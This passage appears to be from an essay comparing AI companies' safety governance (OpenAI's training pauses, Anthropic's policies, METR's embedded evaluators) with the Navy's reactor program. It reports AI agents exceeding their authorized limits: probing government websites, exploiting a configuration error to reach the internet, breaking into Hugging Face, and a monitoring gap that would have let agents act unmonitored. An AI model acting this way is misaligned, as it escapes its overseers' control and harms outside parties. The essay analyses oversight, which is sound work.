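OpenAI paused training again in September. Accounts of the reason differ. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause to agents that behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, without internet access. The pause lasted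 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's September decisions look like wariness. In May, agents reached the internet without permission and the tests continued. When a model did the same in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The warnings were similar, so the company had probably become much more willing to act on them. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is even stronger evidence of wariness, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over test results, before any customer had used the model.

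But all of this came after the break-in at Hugging Face, and most people are careful just after an accident. Before July 11, the longest interruption the warnings led to was two days. The Navy also created SUBSAFE only after Thresher sank, so a late start does not mean the wariness will be shallow or brief. Still, the Navy's wariness faded over the next two decades. It will be easier to judge OpenAI after a quiet year, when a competitor has just released a better model and an alarm goes off that is probably false.

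OpenAI has also changed its rules so that when its monitors raise one of the most severe alarms, on-call staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. The Columbia investigators likewise wanted NASA to put the burden of proof on those who said it was safe to continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. It plans to clarify who can pause work and who can approve restarting it, which suggests this was not clear enough before.

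According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company expanded these monitors already knowing what the incident looked like, so this is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. Dangerous runs are also rare, so most alarms will probably be false. After a few months without a real incident, somebody may suggest making the monitors less sensitive.

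In October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

### Safety teams and their companies

Dario Amodei and several colleagues resigned from OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Leaving freed them from OpenAI's priorities, but they now run a parent institution themselves, with products to sell and investors to satisfy. In 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

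In July 2023, OpenAI announced a safety team, called Superalignment, to study how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had just quit, so his account may be one-sided, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

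If Leike is right, the Superalignment team needed computer chips that the product teams also wanted, and had to ask the company's executives for them. Rickover had largely solved this problem. Unlike him, the team had no second institution to turn to, and it lasted ten months.

Anthropic relied on a written policy, in which it pledged to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic can make a reasonable case for the change, since stopping alone might leave the most advanced AI to less careful developers. But a pledge that applies only when a company is well ahead will rarely apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The original pledge was also much easier to drop than the protections for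 Naval Reactors, which only Congress can remove.

Anthropic's critics list other signs that commercial aims are taking priority, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. Amodei responded to one critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety or on principle. It had delayed a model called Mythos, filtered out dangerous biological information very aggressively, and refused to sell to companies based in China. The blogger thezvi accepts that these were large sacrifices, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Sacrifices like these show that people with safety concerns have influence in the company, but not whether they would prevail if a pause threatened its position.

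In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole AI industry to slow down. Two months later, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei could be sincere and still run a company that is speeding up, if he thinks slowing down works only when everyone does it. His safety staff would then work for a chief executive who shares their concerns but does not slow the company down.

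### Today's safeguards and Naval Reactors

AI companies now have several kinds of safeguard. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. It has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The table compares two of these arrangements with the Navy's reactor office:

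| | Director of Naval Reactors | OpenAI's board committee | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | Eight years, with protection in law | Depends on the board | Depends on Anthropic's consent |
| Money | Two government departments | The organization it oversees | METR does not take payment for its assessments |
| Information | Has its own representatives in shipyards | Gets briefings from the company | Has access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff |
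| Power to stop work | Sets technical requirements and decides on exceptions | Can delay a release | None, but can publish its findings |

The committee's power to delay a release, which OpenAI announced in 2024, would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the danger arose during testing and OpenAI never intended to release the model that caused most of the trouble. On June 27, on-call staff advised on whether to stop, and OpenAI's account of that day mentions neither the committee nor the advisory group. A power to delay releases does not cover testing, whereas the Navy holds Naval Reactors responsible for its training reactors as well as those at sea.

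Anthropic's trust has a similar limitation. It can choose directors, who can replace the chief executive, but that is a slow way to stop a test. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. This is weaker protection than an act of Congress, and the weakness could matter more once the company has public shareholders.

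Outside evaluation has advanced the most. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal version of the report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's.

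UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that the researchers have company laptops, office space and many of the tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use. Anthropic has given up its right to block their reports. It can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, but they can say publicly what kind of material they removed and whether they thought the request was justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. A team like this could have asked the people on call why they let a test continue, which the investigators at OpenAI were not there to do.

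Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government inspectors stationed permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that this comparison works against the company. Banks get rotating teams of examiners with decades of practice, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR can only publish. The Air Force's nuclear mission declined for 15 years despite repeated reports warning about it.

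Another possible safeguard is a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's risk reports serve a similar purpose. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, as SUBSAFE does on shipbuilders, but SUBSAFE's reviewers see the evidence before a submarine goes to sea.

The outside review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on November 5 and assessed the models that the company had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An early-warning threshold is much less useful if people are still discussing whether a model crossed it nearly four months later. NASA's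 engineers also had a limit for how much an O-ring could erode, and flights continued after a joint exceeded it.

### Where the comparison with the Navy fails

AI companies differ from the Navy in two ways that no committee can fix. Rickover's engineers and crews could spend years learning a few types of reactor, but AI companies replace their models every few months, often before anyone understands the old ones well. The Navy can also keep a submarine in port for extra repairs without a rival firm taking over its missions, while an AI company that pauses may lose customers, researchers and investors.

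Competition also makes companies less open. Anthropic removed a lot of material from METR's November report on how fast the company was developing AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made METR's conclusions harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He may well be right, but the public then has to trust METR as it once had to trust Anthropic. Naval Reactors also keeps secrets, but it answers to Congress and two government departments.

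AI companies also have no settled routine. Carrier crews notice a message that does not fit because they have heard thousands of landings. OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which did things nobody had seen an AI do before. The staff on call had little idea what a normal hacking test looked like, so they had difficulty recognizing an abnormal one.

AI companies do, however, have two advantages over most organizations that have tried to copy HROs. Stopping a test is nearly always harmless, as is stopping work on a carrier's flight deck, whereas stopping in the middle of surgery can be harmful. AI companies also get evidence much faster, since they can run a test thousands of times in a week, while the shuttle flew only a few times a year. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and OpenAI's agents also shared what they learned, so a company may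 learn little more from 10,000 runs without incident than from a few hundred independent ones.
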